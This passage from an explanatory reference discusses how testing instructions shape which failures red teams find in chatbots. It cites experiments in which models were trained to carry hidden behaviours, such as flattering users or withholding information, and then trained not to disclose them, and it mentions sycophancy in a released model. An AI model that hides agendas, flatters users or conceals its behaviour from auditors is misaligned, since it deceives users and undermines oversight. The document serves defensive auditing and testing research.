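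Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as the investigators. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In one version of the test, the agent could also read the results of Petri, a program that had expanded 106 standard instructions into test conversations with the model.

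| | Agent alone | Agent with Petri's results |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the model agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Found that the model withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Correct across all behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Petri's results helped with one behaviour and hindered with the other. The standard instructions mostly concerned dramatic situations in which a model could sabotage something. Agents that read the results asked the model about a third as many of their own questions as agents working alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Similarly, the students with hypotheses were less likely to find the gorilla.

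The two behaviours in the table are extreme cases, and the agents received test results along with the effects of the instructions that produced them. The agents also knew there was something to find, and people might rely less on a summary than the agents did. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that guidance can hide a known failure in an AI model, because the researchers knew what each model had been trained to do.

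The method takes a lot of work. Training a model to have one behaviour took 6,000 sample conversations or 40,000 documents, followed by more training to keep it from disclosing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted this way may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. An easier check would be to insert a few faulty replies, such as a wrong dose, into saved conversations and ask testers to review them. That would show whether testers notice and report such failures, but not whether they would have raised the subject themselves.

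### Comparing the results with failures after release

A test team can compare its findings with the failures users meet after release, which don't depend on anyone's choice of what to plant. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by simulating ordinary use, then measured the rates in real conversations. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. They were also better than results from deliberately difficult prompts at showing whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

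Accurate predictions for 20 categories are not evidence about any category outside those 20. An AI grader also labelled both the simulated and the real conversations. If it failed to recognise some kind of harm, both sets of figures would omit that harm and would still match.

The researchers included a separate test designed to detect any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. That is a demanding standard, but a failure just below that rate would still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

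Treating users as the second team in a capture-recapture estimate would make the estimate too high. The developer will have fixed many of the failures that testers found, and users can't rediscover those, so the overlap will be too small.

Individual complaints may be more useful than the total number of complaints. For each serious failure that appears after release, the developer can search the test records to see whether anyone tried the subject, produced the failure, noticed it or reported it. If nobody tried the subject, the team needs different instructions. If a saved conversation contains the failure but nobody marked it, the team may need specialists, or testers with fewer competing tasks. OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so better topic coverage would not have solved that problem.

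This check comes too late to help users who have already experienced the failure, and it misses harms that users don't recognise or complain about. It can still improve the instructions for the next model.

### Letting testers explore before they see the list

One easy change is to give testers a broad goal first and the list of harm categories later, so that the list can't influence their first findings. The argument for this order comes mainly from the survey experiments. AuditBench adds some support, since agents that read Petri's results explored much less on their own. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether exploring first would have helped, and no experiment with AI models appears to compare the two orders.

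The main drawback of an open round is the time it takes. In Walter's experiments, many people given a goal and no help with methods found almost nothing. An open round may therefore suit experienced testers and subject specialists better than beginners. It could also start with a short lesson that teaches methods through unrelated examples, as the Korean study's strategy cards did.

An open round can also take place early in a model's development. Ahmad and colleagues write that access to a version without safeguards can allow open-ended discovery of new risks. However, some findings will be out of date once the developer adds safeguards or improves the model.

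Automated tests can free up the time. Ahmad and colleagues describe people writing a first set of attacks, which software then expands into many more. Once people understand a failure well enough for software to check for it reliably, they no longer need to spend much of each exercise looking for it. They would still need to review the automated test occasionally, because it will have its designer's blind spots.

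### Giving teams different instructions

In the invented example, complementary lists raised the number of failure types found from 47 to 62. That gain assumes someone could write a second list of exactly the 50 types missing from the first. More realistically, the second author might repeat 40 of the original types and add only 10 new ones. The two teams would then find about 50 types, barely more than 47.

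An experiment with software inspections is also a reason for caution. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, had 30 graduate students read requirements from the perspective of a user, a designer or a tester, ten for each. Each group had its own instructions and way of analysing the text. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found per hour or in which ones they found. The researchers calculated that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences.

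The result may not apply to chatbots, because all the students read the same document and so had every defect in front of them, whatever their perspective. A chatbot tester sees only the replies to their own messages, so instructions that send testers to different subjects should make more difference than instructions to read the same text in different ways. The usability teams that set more tasks and found more problems fit this explanation, as does the contrast between the AuditBench agents with and without Petri's results.

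If the explanation is right, teams should differ in the situations they test, not only in the roles they play. For example, one team could test health advice in English while another tests help with schoolwork in Khmer. Assigning one team to "think like an attacker" and another to "think like a regulator" might achieve less if both start with weapons and hate speech.

Feffer and colleagues point out that rewriting an AI attacker's instructions costs almost nothing compared with using a stronger attacker or a more elaborate system. Their experiment didn't count distinct failure types, so it doesn't show how much variety extra sets of instructions add. When people do the testing, each new set of instructions needs testers, and the results become harder to compare. A developer can make comparison easier by giving every team a small common set of tasks alongside its own.

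### Session charters and second passes

Red teams could also work from charters, as exploratory testers do. A charter for a chatbot might read: "For 45 minutes, plan meals for a relative with kidney disease. Look for advice that could make them ill. Write down anything else that surprises you." This specifies the situation and the kind of harm, but the tester decides what messages to send and which specific failures to look for.

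A set of 30 charters can spread testers across many uses while leaving a record of what they tried. Swedish practitioners thought a similar level of guidance was good for tracking coverage. In the jEdit experiments, the explorers worked from charters, and those given enough time found about as many defects as people with detailed test cases. STAR's instructions for red teamers resemble charters, but no study has isolated the effect of using charters to test an AI model.

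Someone still has to choose the 30 situations, and that person's assumptions will limit the test. A team could leave a third of the charters blank and let testers write them after the first sessions, based on whatever seemed odd to them. This follows Cordes's proposal that users define some of the tasks in a usability test. Blank charters make coverage less predictable, and some testers will choose something easy.

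A test team can also have the same person test twice under different instructions. Usability specialists do this in a *heuristic walkthrough*. An evaluator first works through a list of typical tasks with some guiding questions, then explores the product freely with a few general design principles in mind. The method draws on three older ones: the heuristic evaluation, which checks a product against general principles; the cognitive walkthrough, which follows tasks step by step; and the usability walkthrough.

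In a controlled comparison, *Heuristic Walkthroughs* (Sears, 1997) found that adding free exploration to a structured method, the cognitive walkthrough, revealed more problems than the walkthrough alone. The combined method also produced fewer false reports than heuristic evaluation, which relies on free exploration without that structure, but Sears doesn't claim that it revealed more problems than heuristic evaluation.

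The heuristic walkthrough puts the guided pass first, whereas the survey experiments suggest putting it second. Working through tasks first teaches testers how the product behaves, so they can explore it more skilfully afterwards, while exploring first keeps the tasks from shaping what they look for. For chatbots, the better order may depend on whether the testers already know the system, but no evidence from AI testing supports either order. Two passes also take longer than one, and tired testers may do the second badly.

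### Somewhere to report everything else

Testers need a way to report findings that fit none of the listed categories. The simplest is a text box for unexpected findings, placed before the category list on the reporting form, and a named person should read every entry. The team should state in the instructions that these findings count, and any payment for findings should cover them too.

There is only weak evidence that giving testers a channel to report failures outside their instructions increases discoveries. Survey respondents who were told they could give answers outside a list mostly chose from the list, and a final open question didn't close the gap between the students with and without hypotheses. STAR's form for breaches of other rules did collect additional failures, but all of those rules came from the same policy. No experiment with AI models has compared the same instructions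 with and without such a channel.

The first invented example in this reference shows why a text box can't do much alone. A team held 1,000 conversations and filed an average of 0.2 reports of an unlisted failure. Only 1% of the conversations touched on the right subject, and testers reported only 40% of the cases they noticed. If a better form raised the reporting rate to 90%, the average would rise to 0.45. Raising the share of conversations on the right subject to 5%, with the old form, would produce one report on average. Making both changes would produce 2.25.

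A reporting channel also creates work, because staff have to separate real failures from complaints about tone, duplicates and ordinary mistakes. Most entries may reveal nothing useful, but testers will probably stop using the channel if nobody answers them. A developer can keep the work manageable by reading every entry but investigating only those that are severe or that several testers raise independently. The second rule needs care because it misses failures that only one specialist can recognise.

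### Publishing the instructions

Feffer and colleagues want organisations to publish their testing instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. A doctor, a teacher or a speaker of another language could then notice that nobody tested something they worry about, although publication alone doesn't find failures.

That benefit depends on readers spotting gaps, which people do poorly. The mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree didn't realise how much was missing, and readers of a long list of tested harms could make the same mistake. A report would be more useful if it also listed what the team had left out, such as certain languages, long conversations or particular groups of users. It could give the number of conversations on each subject and the number of findings that fitted no category.

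Kaur's analysis also suggests working out before the test what a clean result could show. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a harmful reply occurs once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If a set of 520 prompts produces no harmful reply, the odds of the higher rate fall by only about a quarter. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the rates apply to this set of prompts, so they do not show how the chatbot responds to subjects the set leaves out.

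Besides the risk of misuse, disclosure can damage a company's reputation, because a company that admits to gaps may look worse than one that says nothing. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the same information from everyone. Developers could also show the full text to a regulator or an outside reviewer in confidence and publish only a summary. Nobody has tested whether publishing instructions leads outsiders to find failures that the original team missed.
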